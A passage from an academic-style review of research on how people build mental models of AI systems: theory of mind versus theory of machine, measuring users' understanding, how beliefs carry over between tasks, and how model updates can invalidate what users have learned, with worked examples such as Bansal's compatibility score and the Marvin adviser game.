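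Mental terms can still be useful for describing a system's limits. "Vicki can't make out small objects, so it goes by the main colour" explains a mistake by what the system fails to perceive, much as we explain a friend's mistake by what the friend didn't see. Someone who thinks this way might also expect trouble with small animals or distant signs, which a memorised list of wrong answers would not suggest. So attributing perceptions and beliefs may help people generalise, as long as they don't assume that the system perceives what they do.

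Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow for everyone who predicts a system well. By Premack and Woodruff's definition, only people who attribute mental states have a theory of mind. A participant who noticed that Vicki nearly always answers "no", but attributed no mental states to it, would do well in the experiment without a theory of mind. The office worker who thought that the manager set the screen's colour by hand did have a theory of mind, but it was about the manager and it was false. Chandrasekaran and colleagues defend their tasks by comparing them with a standard psychological test in which people see a photograph of someone's eyes and choose the adjective that best describes that person's mental state. However, participants in their tasks make judgements only about Vicki's answers, not about mental states.

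### Other names, and an objection to mental vocabulary

Some psychologists prefer the term "theory of machine". In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* defines it as people's beliefs about how intelligent systems work, what information they use, what they can do and how they might behave. The term covers this knowledge without implying that the system has a mind, and it includes people who think of Vicki as a set of habits. The article also gives a practical reason to distinguish the two ideas. Social reasoning is a convenient way to cope with an opaque system, but people who judge every machine by comparison with humans may overlook differences between AI systems.

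The term "theory of machine" doesn't entirely solve the problem, however. *Lay Theories About Artificial Versus Artificial Intelligence* says that theory of machine also involves attributing thought processes or mental states to algorithms. Research under that name has also mostly studied how people think algorithms differ from humans, which is much more general than knowing that a particular model can't count.

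Yin and colleagues object to mental vocabulary more fundamentally. They argue that researchers who attribute a theory of mind to AI are describing predictions of behaviour, which a system can produce by matching patterns in human writing, without any experience of its own. They mainly dispute the claim that AI can model people, but they also argue that users attribute mental states to AI systems that the systems don't have.

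Part of their evidence is that GPT-4 correctly answered about 90% of questions about what characters in a story knew, but only about half of those about what the characters would do and 15% of those asking it to judge their behaviour. We can infer little about current models from a result for such an old one. They also argue that high scores can't show that a system has a mind, because behaviour alone never could. If so, it is unclear why low scores should show that it lacks one.

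Yin and colleagues nevertheless keep the term "mutual theory of mind" and recommend studying how people and AI systems adapt to each other. They object less to the term than to inferring a mind from successful prediction. They are right that the results described here do not support that inference. People predict chess programs by treating them as if they wanted to win, and this works whether or not the programs want anything. The same can happen when the target is human. Premack and Woodruff staged the films they showed to the chimpanzee Sarah, so she could pick the right photograph by attributing to the actor a desire for bananas that he may not have had.

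For Dennett, whether a system "really" has beliefs depends only on how reliably the intentional stance predicts its behavior. Even on his view, if people predict Vicki best by learning its habits rather than by taking that stance, their success gives no reason to credit it with beliefs. Philosophers who think belief requires something more, such as conscious experience or the right kind of inner workings, can accept every result in the experiment and still deny that Vicki believes anything. "Theory of AI's mind" is therefore best read as a label for what a user knows about a system, with no commitment about whether the system has a mind.

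### Whether people who read others well do better with AI

If people use social reasoning on AI systems, those who are good at understanding other people might have an advantage. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, examined this with data from 667 people who answered questions in subjects such as mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?* reports that people working alone got about 56% of the answers right, while GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama 39%.

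To allow for differences between people and questions, Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability and difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form,

probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

so a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. By these estimates, GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. The people who did worst alone gained most, though the most able people still did best overall.

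Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that performing well alone and performing well with AI are distinct abilities. A model that separated the two predicted people's answers better than one that did not, by about five standard errors. People with better theory of mind tended to perform better with AI, but not alone. Theory of mind is therefore unlikely to be just a proxy for general intelligence, which should have helped in both cases.

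In their summary of the study, Riedl and Weidmann describe this relationship without putting a number on it. Riedl and Rosas give one related figure, an estimated benefit from having AI of −0.07 (interval −0.84 to 0.70) for people with a theory-of-mind score of zero. They conclude that such people get no benefit, but the interval is too wide to rule out a large one. On the logarithmic scale usual for such models, 0.70 would double the odds of a right answer. It is also close to 0.80, their estimate of people's improvement on questions the AI could not solve alone, which they treat as a substantial gain.

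Riedl's explanation is that theory of mind shows in how people write to the chatbot. Some participants wrote "Help me answer this question" without including the question, which suggests that they hadn't considered what the chatbot could see. Others told it they were bad at mathematics and asked for an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old. The study also found that the quality of the chatbot's responses varied with moment-to-moment changes in how much perspective-taking a person showed. This strengthens the explanation, because a stable trait such as education can't account for changes within one person. But people may also find it easier to explain what they need when they already half understand the question, which could improve the responses too.

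Riedl's conclusion that "there's no special AI skill", only ordinary social skill, goes further than the study supports. Remembering to include the question requires knowing what information the chatbot has, which is the same for practically every chatbot. Vicki's users, however, learned about the limits of a particular system, such as its inability to count, from examples of its behaviour. Someone with excellent social skills who had never seen Vicki's answers would have no reason to suspect that it answers "2" so often, and might even be at a disadvantage if they assumed that it reasons as people do. Neither experiment tested whether people who understand others well also learn a system's quirks faster.

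## How the skill is measured, and whether it carries over to new tasks

Comparing how quickly people learn a system's quirks requires a measure of how well they have learned them, and researchers have not settled on one. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies of how people understand AI systems. The choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of mental models. Some studies evaluated a particular system, while others used one to find out what people believe about a whole class of systems. Some examined functional or structural knowledge, and others examined the analogies people drew or the human traits they attributed to the system.

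*[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal written in 2026, sorts methods for studying mental models into four groups: interviews and open questions, thinking aloud or teaching someone else, tests and rating scales, and drawings or card sorting. Each group rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes the results hard to compare. The proposal also gives the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent (a program that writes and edits code on its own) cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells a version-control program what to leave out. If that belief is false, the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to another company. The same programmer might predict the agent's code very well and so score high on a prediction test. Only a question about what the agent can read would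 reveal the false belief.

### What each measure can miss

Research on how people learn about AI systems relies mainly on six measures, and people can get misleading scores on all of them:

| Measure | Someone may score well because they | Someone may score badly although they |
|---|---|---|
| Stated explanations | can repeat a tutorial, but not apply it | have a skill that is hard to put into words |
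| Predictions of outputs | know the system's commonest answers | know how to correct the system |
| Predictions of errors | know how often it fails, but not where | know what it will answer, but not the right answer |
| Quality of training examples | have an easy problem or a forgiving learner | understand the learner, but lack suitable examples |
| Money lost against an ideal user | play safe when mistakes are expensive | know where the system fails, but misjudge the stakes |
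| Belief ratings | have the right average for the wrong reasons | rarely bother to move the slider |

Explanations also depend on when and how researchers ask for them. Block and Ragan, in *Micro-entries*, point out that people interviewed after a session may forget details and overgeneralize, while people asked to think aloud tend to stop talking when the task gets difficult. Written tests have problems too. In Rismani and colleagues' experiment with a writing assistant, people who had watched the longer explanation did better on the test of understanding overall but worse than the others on one item, which stated that the assistant "does not rely on AI" (p < 0.05). Interviews confirmed that everybody knew it used AI, so the researchers suspect that people overlooked the "not". All the participants also noticed that the assistant's suggestions contained mistakes, but they didn't catch every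 mistake and accepted some faulty suggestions.

Asking people to predict what a system will do spares them from having to put their knowledge into words, but it doesn't show what they know. As Kandul and colleagues (2023) note, someone could predict an AI's performance just by looking at its past accuracy, without understanding how it works. Researchers may also use prediction as a stand-in for the decisions people would make with a system. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, warned against relying on such substitutes, or on people's own opinions, when evaluating explanations of AI.

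Measuring what people gain or lose by their decisions comes closer to what matters in practice. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 45 people a program that translates spoken French into English. Participants saw a translated passage and a question about it, and could send any sentence to a "professional" for a correct translation. A second program then answered the question from the resulting text. The researchers had chosen questions that this program could answer from a correct translation, so participants only had to find the sentences whose errors would mislead it. For a right answer, they earned

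12 × (1 − sentences sent ÷ sentences in the passage)

points, and they lost 6 points if they missed the critical error. Regret is the difference between the best possible score and the actual one.

Suppose a passage has four sentences, one of which contains a critical error. The best possible score is 9 points, for sending only that sentence. Someone who sends it along with one other gets 6 points, a regret of 3, and someone who misses it gets −6, a regret of 15. Someone who always sends all four sentences has perfect accuracy but earns no points. Their regret of 9 shows that they aren't using any knowledge of where the translation fails.

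The 13 participants who knew little French improved less in accuracy than other people, if at all, and their regret rose over the 16 questions because they tended to send extra sentences to avoid the penalty. Among people with intermediate or fluent French, regret fell with practice. Another group saw likely errors highlighted in the translation, which raised their accuracy but limited what they learned, since they came to rely on the highlighting. Testing people with such help still on the screen therefore can't show what they would know without it.

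Han and colleagues decided against asking people to rate the quality of each translation and comparing the ratings with a standard score, because such scores can penalise small flaws of style and miss an error that changes the answer. A user who ignored the small flaws would do badly on that measure, even though ignoring them does no harm in practice.

Any of these measures can also hide learning if researchers report only an average. Someone who improves from 50% to 90% may have the same average as someone who stays at 70%. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) examined 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Only ten gave participants the right answers as they went along, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed.

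The lack of feedback may have made AI explanations look worse than they are. In studies that gave explanations without feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (Hedges' g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies might explain the difference in results.

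Block and Ragan recommend tracking learning as it happens by having people repeatedly write down the patterns they notice and their explanations for them. They also expect the writing to help people understand the system better, so a study would need a comparison group that writes nothing to show what people learn from use alone.

### New problems, new tasks and new systems

Even a good measure only shows what someone knows about the situation in which they were tested. What people have learned about a system may or may not help them elsewhere, and it matters what has changed. Suppose Alice has found out that her mail program counts senders' names along with all the other words in a message. She might then meet any of the following:

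- **A new problem with the same algorithm.** Alice uses the same program for a second account with different folders. The trained model is new, so she can't yet predict where messages will go. But the counting rule is the same, and she still knows that filing too many of Bob's messages in one folder will attract the rest of his mail.
- **A new kind of task.** The program offers to draft replies as well. Its success at filing may tell her little about its writing, and the part that writes may work on entirely different principles.
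- **A new system.** Alice switches to another company's mail program. It does the same job, but it may not treat senders' names as words at all.

Göpfert and colleagues found that people teaching a nearest-neighbour learner improved over successive maps, so their skill carried over to new problems with the same algorithm. In Zhu and colleagues' study, people trained to teach robots also did better with movements they had not practised. In both cases, people transferred knowledge of how to teach.

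Research on the other two kinds of carry-over has mostly measured expectations or trust. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, cite two examples involving new systems. Richardson and colleagues found that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. Manoli and colleagues found that people who saw one AI system behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general, but generalised less from a human's harmful behaviour. Neither result shows that people had learned anything useful about the new system.

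### Beliefs that follow people to the next task

Biswas and colleagues' own experiment tested what happens when one assistant does several kinds of work. They gave 240 people three tasks with the same simulated AI: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. They fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. Everyone did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order, for 7,200 rounds in all. In each round, participants either answered or let the AI answer, saw the right answer and the AI's, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

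People's ratings partly carried over from one task to the next. Someone whose rating at the end of one task was 10 points higher began the next with a rating about 3 points higher (p < 0.001), or 4 points in a simpler analysis. The researchers estimated that a 10-point higher rating was associated with just under 20% higher odds of letting the AI answer. People who were more confident in their own ability were less likely to let it answer.

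Some of this apparent carry-over could reflect people's general trust in machines. Someone who trusts all machines will give high ratings in every task, even if nothing carries over between them, and people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust started tasks with ratings about 8 points higher. The analysis allowed for stable differences between people, but with only two changes of task per person, it may not have removed them completely. The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task is better evidence because it depended on the random order, not on personality. This accuracy also predicted people's starting ratings when the analysis left out their final ratings from the previous task. When the analysis included both, only the final ratings predicted starting ratings. Experience of one task therefore affected expectations of the next, apparently through the impression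 it left.

### Comparing people with a Bayesian learner

Within each task, the researchers compared people's changes of mind with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. They used a Beta-binomial model, which treats a starting belief as though it came from a number of imaginary earlier answers. If the starting belief is p and the number of imaginary answers is S, then after c right answers and w wrong ones the belief should be

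(S × p + c) ÷ (S + c + w)

A large S means that a person needs a lot of evidence to move far from their starting belief. To estimate S, the researchers asked each person before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong.

Suppose a participant starts at 50%, and says that a right answer would raise this to 60% and a wrong one would lower it to 40%. That fits an S of 4, as if the participant had already seen two right answers and two wrong ones. One more right answer would make three out of five, or 60%, and one more wrong answer would make two out of five, or 40%. The AI then judges ten sentences and gets three right. The participant's belief should now be

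(4 × 0.5 + 3) ÷ (4 + 3 + 7) = 5 ÷ 14 ≈ 36%

Real participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula implies they should. They moved an estimated 0.52 of the Bayesian step, or between 0.47 and 0.49 when the researchers were less strict about inconsistent answers to the two "what if" questions. At half the Bayesian rate, the participant in the example would end up estimating the AI's accuracy at about 43%, still well above the true figure of 30%.

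Because S comes from people's own answers, this benchmark doesn't impose an outside view of how firmly they should hold their beliefs. If they also moved at half the Bayesian rate in the first round, they moved half as far as they had just said they would. They may have learned too slowly or overestimated how much a single answer would change their beliefs.

### Unchanged beliefs and unmoved sliders

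Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of the ratings were exactly the same as the one before. The estimated average update was 0.49 of the Bayesian step across all ratings, but 0.95 among those that changed. The low overall average therefore reflects many ratings that did not move and a smaller number that moved about as far as they should, rather than everybody always moving half as far as they should.

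The 0.95 doesn't mean that people are nearly perfect learners, because selecting only the ratings that moved leaves out the clearest cases of underreaction. Nor does an unmoved slider prove that someone learned nothing. Suppose that a participant's belief is 90% after nine rounds, with an S of 10, and the AI is right again. The formula recommends an increase of

(1 − 0.9) ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.005

or half a percentage point, which hardly anyone would bother to report. People did change their ratings more often after surprising results, which is what one would expect if they reported only the changes that seemed large enough.

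Small changes can't account for all of the unmoved sliders. Some participants kept the same rating through all 30 rounds of a task, although the results they saw were about as surprising as other people's. Both these participants and those who moved the slider began with ratings about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy. By the end, the average error had fallen to 21 points among those who had moved the slider at least once, but was still 30 among those who never had. The people who never moved it either didn't learn or didn't report what they learned. Their decisions might help to tell which, because someone who gradually stops letting the AI judge grammar has learned something even if their rating stays the same.

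### One general ability or several

People might carry expectations from one topic to another because they think of an AI system as generally clever or stupid. Kelly and colleagues tested this with 203 people, who answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the true scores. The researchers had chosen AI systems that were about as accurate as the people on each topic, so any large difference between participants' estimates for other people and for AI systems had to come from the participants' expectations.

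The analysis used item response theory, the same kind of model that Riedl and Weidmann used to estimate people's abilities. But Kelly and colleagues also applied it to abilities that people attribute to others. In their model, a participant's estimate of another's score depends on

a − d

where a is the ability that the participant attributes to the other person or AI system, and d is how difficult the participant thinks the questions are for it. One version of the model used a single a for all topics, and another used a separate a for each topic. The researchers tested how well each version predicted participants' estimates for the last four sets. For AI systems, the version with separate abilities gave the estimates that people actually made a typical probability of 18%, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for random guessing. So people do notice that an AI system is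 better at some topics than at others.

However, participants expected an AI system's abilities to be much more closely related than another person's, although the true correlations were similar. This expectation can mislead people. After the first round of feedback on the less accurate AI systems, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though their first estimates for mathematics and video games were already too low. After all 16 sets, their estimates for the topics were still closer together than the true scores.

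### From one answer to another question

People can see results for each of four trivia topics, but language models answer so many kinds of question that users have to guess how well the models will do on most of them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people use the answers they have seen to form expectations about other questions. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks.

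For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. People can't judge a model's arithmetic from what it knows about a television comedy, for instance. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. According to its predictions, a wrong answer has a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate for another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. Difficulty seems to matter too. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colours has little effect on what people expect for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer makes them more doubtful.

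It is sensible to infer a person's ability at one task from their success at another, but language models don't always fail where people do. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly worked out an economic quantity but got a simple sum wrong. People who saw the model's correct economics answer became more confident that it could do the sum.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can do worse in use. They imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. The user sees that the first model can only do arithmetic, gives it only those ten questions and gets ten right answers. The second model seems good at all mathematics, so the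 user gives it all thirty questions and gets wrong answers to the ten on single-variable calculus.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their answers. The score for each question was

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the expected chance of a right answer, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. The researchers then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. With an α of 1, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. With an α of 99, meant for situations where mistakes are very costly, it had the worst, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

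The evidence for this reversal is thin. With an α of 99, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers estimated these scores from 500 pairs of questions, using BERT in place of people. The score also depends on what people believe, not on what they would do. An α of 99 represents a user who needs to be 99% sure before relying on the model. If that user is 60% sure of a wrong answer, the model's score drops, even though the user wouldn't rely on the model. The mistaken inferences about particular questions, such as the simple sum, are better established than the ranking.

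### When carry-over is skill and when it is error

Carrying knowledge over to a new situation is a skill if that situation resembles the old one in the respect that matters, and if the person relies on the resemblance no more than is warranted. Biswas and colleagues used a stricter standard, treating the three tasks as unrelated and any carry-over between them as irrational. But their participants had no way of knowing that the tasks were unrelated. If assistants that are good at one task tend to be good at others, it is reasonable to expect somewhat more of an assistant that has just done well on a different task.

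In this experiment, carrying expectations over from one task to the next was bound to mislead people, because higher accuracy on one task meant lower accuracy, on average, on the next. Each participant did one task at each accuracy level (30%, 60% and 90%), so the AI's accuracy on the next task averaged 45% after the 90% task and 75% after the 30% task. Participants' expectations were inaccurate, but not necessarily unreasonable.

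Kelly and colleagues' participants made a clearer error. They received feedback on every topic, which gave them evidence that an AI system's abilities were about as closely correlated as a person's, but they still expected the AI's to be more so.

People also misjudge AI by assuming that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reports laboratory experiments in which this assumption distorted people's beliefs about AI, which can lead to poor decisions about whether to use it. A system that fails at something people find easy may still perform well overall. The finding that people project human difficulty onto AI is somewhat at odds with another of Kelly and colleagues' results. Among people who received no feedback, estimates of another person's performance rose and fell with estimates of their own, but estimates of an AI system's performance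 depended little on how well they thought they had done. Perhaps people think about what is difficult for humans in general rather than for themselves, or expect computers to be good at trivia however hard it is.

There is more reason to expect knowledge of a learning algorithm to carry over, since the algorithm can stay the same while the problems change. Alice's knowledge about senders' names applies to her second account because the program there counts words in the same way. If she knows why it applies, she can also work out when it won't, for instance in a program that ignores senders. A user who has only learned to "mix up the senders" can't work this out. Structural knowledge might therefore be more useful in new situations than in the one where people learned it. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues' workshop proposal cites research in which understanding how a system works internally helped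 people transfer their skills, but much of that research concerned devices and text editors that did not learn from their users.

A direct test would compare experienced users with newcomers on the same new task, before either group received any feedback on it. The carry-over would be a skill if the experienced users did better and an error if they did worse. Biswas and colleagues' data would allow this comparison for beliefs, because a third of the participants did each task first and so had nothing to carry over from an earlier one.

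## Why a small change in the algorithm can invalidate what users learned

Alice's knowledge of her mail program's learning algorithm can stop helping her if the provider replaces the algorithm, even if the screen looks the same. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) lists more training data and advances in algorithms or optimization as the usual reasons for an update. A model can also become less reliable without being updated. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes how models get worse as the world changes and stops matching the data they learned from. For example, a hospital's new records software may format the same information differently, or news of a celebrity's rare illness may lead many more people to get tested for it.

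The argument that updates can undo what users know has four premises:

1. Through use, people learn regularities in how a system responds.
2. These regularities depend on assumptions built into the learning algorithm.
3. A small edit to the algorithm can change those assumptions, and with them the system's responses to many inputs at once.
4. Nothing on the screen need show that this has happened.

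If all four are true, users may go on acting on knowledge that no longer holds.

People who taught coloured maps to a nearest-neighbour learner got better from one map to the next, which supports the first premise. The support is weaker for other systems. People who taught a decision tree may not have improved at all, and if users haven't learned anything about a system, changing its algorithm can't invalidate what they know about it.

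The fourth premise also has some direct evidence. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people search for matches to historical portraits, using one of two face-recognition models in each trial. After each trial, people said whether the model had changed since the previous trial. They were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for a related problem, in which users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system.

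The second and third premises are claims about algorithms, so a worked example can show more than an experiment with people.

### One click, three learners

An algorithm that learns from a handful of examples has to guess about inputs those examples don't cover. Machine-learning researchers call the assumptions behind its guesses its inductive bias. Algorithms with different inductive biases can respond differently to the same click.

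Take a small version of the map task, with a square map that runs from 0 to 8 in both directions. The first coordinate of a point is its distance from the left edge (x), and the second is its height (y). The user has clicked on two red points, at (2,2) and (2,6), and one blue point, at (6,4). Now the user adds a red example at (5,6), near the top. The table shows what happens at (5,2), directly below the new example and four units away from it:

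| Learner | Colour of (5,2) before | Colour of (5,2) after |
|---|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour | blue | blue |
| Decision tree | blue | red |
| Three nearest neighbours | red | red |

The first learner gives every point the colour of the closest example. The point (5,2) is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 units from the blue example, 3 units from the closest old red example and 4 units from the new red one, so it stays blue.

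Göpfert and colleagues used a standard decision tree method called CART, which chooses a test to separate the colours by scoring how mixed they are on either side. Before the click, the best test is whether x is less than 4, halfway between the red examples at x = 2 and the blue one at x = 6. The new red example is at x = 5, on what was the blue side. Moving the line to 5.5, halfway between 5 and 6, still separates the colours with a single test. Everything between 4 and 5.5 then turns red, from the top of the map to the bottom, including (5,2).

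The third learner takes a vote among the three closest examples. Before the click there are only three examples, two of them red, so red wins everywhere. After the click, any three of the four examples include at least two red, so red still wins everywhere, even at the point the user marked as blue.

On a map of this size, the click turns about 14% of the area red with one nearest neighbour and about 19% with the tree. Someone who watched only how much of the map changed might hardly notice a difference, but the changes happen in different places. A person who has practised with one nearest neighbour learns that a click affects only the area around it, so they don't check the bottom of the map after clicking near the top. With a decision tree, a click can also change distant areas, so this habit leaves errors there uncorrected. The same person has also learned that one example is enough to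 make a colour appear on the map. With three nearest neighbours, a colour needs at least two examples before it appears.

A programmer can turn the first learner into the third by changing a single number. A change to the inputs can matter just as much. For example, the programmer could rescale the map's coordinates so that vertical distances count double. With one nearest neighbour, the blue example would then be √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1 units from (5,2), and the red example at (2,2) would still be 3 units away, so the point would be red even before the click. The same rescaling has no effect on the decision tree's map, because the tree's splits depend only on the order of the examples along each axis and the midpoints between them.

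Other edits make no difference here. A programmer could replace Gini impurity, the measure CART uses to score its tests, with entropy, another standard measure. The two formulas look quite different, but both give the best score to a test that separates the colours perfectly, so the tree's lines would stay the same. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to its effect on users, and the third premise is true only as a claim that a small edit *can* change a lot.

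Changing the algorithm may also affect how soon users see their examples take effect. Göpfert and colleagues tried many other algorithms and settings before choosing their two learners. The more complex ones, especially those with curved boundaries and a penalty on complicated models, needed far more examples and larger maps before teaching them felt interactive. A user who switched to one of these from the nearest-neighbour learner might conclude that clicking no longer worked.

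### How many old successes an update keeps

People who use a trained model without teaching it rely on it to stay right in the cases where it was right before. In Bansal and colleagues' example, a program predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. After a year, a doctor has learned that its predictions for elderly patients are reliable. The developer then installs a model that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors and keeps trusting the program's predictions for these patients.

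Bansal and colleagues borrow the idea of backward compatibility from software engineering, where a new version is backward compatible if older software still works with it. They call an update locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new model is right on every input where the old model was right and the user trusted it. An update is globally compatible if the new model is right on every input where the old one was right, regardless of what users trust. A globally compatible update is therefore locally compatible with every user's mental model, which matters to developers who can't track thousands of them.

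Few updates meet that standard completely, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close they come:

compatibility score = inputs that both models get right ÷ inputs that the old model gets right

The score is 1 if the update introduces no new errors, and 0 if the new model is wrong about everything the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues also write that the score is 0 if all the new model's errors are new, but this is a slip. Suppose the old model is right about 80 inputs out of 100 and the new one about 85. Even if all 15 of the new model's errors are on inputs that the old one got right, 65 of the 80 old successes remain, and the score is 65 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.81. In general, as long as the two accuracies add up to at least 1, the score cannot be lower than

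(old accuracy + new accuracy − 1) ÷ old accuracy

For the doctor's program, this minimum is (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.98. A score of 98% would therefore describe the worst update possible at those levels of accuracy, even though it sounds excellent. If a tenth of the doctor's patients are elderly and all the new errors are among them, the program is now wrong about one elderly patient in five. The score doesn't reflect this, because every lost success lowers it by the same amount, wherever it occurs and whether or not anybody relied on it.

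### An adviser that changes halfway through

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of compatibility in a 150-round version of CAJA, the game with the adviser Marvin. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, and the researchers divided the players into three groups:

- **Same error boundary.** Marvin made fewer mistakes, but they followed the same rule as before.
- **Compatible error boundary.** The rule became narrower. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for instance, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares.
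- **Incompatible error boundary.** The new rule included objects that Marvin had previously got right.

In every version, including one where Marvin did not change, performance rose while players learned the original rule and then levelled off. After the incompatible update it dropped, then became stable again as players learned the new rule. Players who received this update did worse than players whose Marvin stayed at 80% accuracy, even though the update had made Marvin more accurate. The compatible update improved performance.

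As with the researchers' other results from this game, the evidence is a graph without significance tests. The comparison between the groups is also slightly uneven. The rule went from two features to three in both the compatible and incompatible groups, but only the incompatible group had to discover the new rule to avoid losing money. Players in the compatible group would lose nothing if they kept avoiding all blue squares. Some of the incompatible group's recovery time may therefore reflect the difficulty of finding a three-feature rule, which new players would also have faced.

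### Why a better adviser can be worth less

The game's payments let us calculate how bad an incompatible update could be. Players earned 4 cents for each right answer they accepted and lost 16 for each wrong one. A player who knew the old Marvin's error boundary perfectly accepted its answers for 80 of every 100 objects and earned an average of 3.2 cents per object.

Now suppose that all of the new Marvin's errors fall where this player trusted the old one. The player still accepts the same 80 objects, but Marvin is right about only 65 of them and wrong about 15. Average earnings per object are

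0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 2.6 − 2.4 = 0.2 cents

The player also continues to press "compute" for the other 20 objects, about which Marvin is now always right. The compatibility score of this update is 0.81, as in the calculation above. The next table compares this player with two others:

| Player | Cents per object before | Cents per object after |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the old error rule throughout | 3.2 | 0.2 |
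| Always knows the current error rule | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Accepts every answer | 0 | 1.0 |

After the update, the player who studied Marvin carefully earns less than the one who never paid attention. The inattentive player benefits from Marvin's higher accuracy, but the careful player now accepts Marvin's answer on some objects it gets wrong and overrides it on some it gets right. The update can add at most 0.2 cents per object to what a perfect player earns, but it can cost an unsuspecting expert 3 cents.

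These figures depend on the large penalty for mistakes. If accepting a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, the expert's earnings would fall from 3.2 cents to 2.0. The calculation also assumes the worst case, in which every error falls where players trusted Marvin. That may not have been true of the incompatible update in the experiment, so players' losses may have been smaller.

### What happens when developers retrain real classifiers

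Bansal and colleagues chose Marvin's new errors to make the update incompatible, so the experiment doesn't show how often real updates are incompatible. They examined this separately by retraining classifiers that predict whether a convicted person will commit another crime, whether a borrower will fail to repay, and whether a patient will die in hospital. They trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, using the same learning algorithm for both, and averaged the results over 500 repetitions. They did this with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and with a multi-layer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network.

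| Algorithm | Prediction | Old model's ROC area | New model's ROC area | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
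| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Each new model had a larger ROC area than the old one, meaning it was more likely to score a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient who died, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Yet the new models got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old models had got right.

This happens because ordinary training takes no account of the old model. The training objective penalises a classifier for each example according to the correct answer and the probability that the classifier gave it. Two candidate models with 15 equally serious errors each are equally good by this standard, even if one repeats 15 old errors and the other makes 15 new ones. (Developers can add a penalty for new errors.)

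The score of 0.40 is low enough to need explaining. If the old model had been right about 80% of patients, for example, a new model that got 60% of those wrong would be wrong about at least 48% of all patients. It could still have a better ROC area, which measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Its accuracy also depends on the cut-off above which it predicts death, so a shift in the cut-off, or in the probabilities on either side of it, may explain part of the incompatibility. Moving a cut-off is a very small change, but the result would be just as relevant to users, because they see the model's answers and not its ranking.

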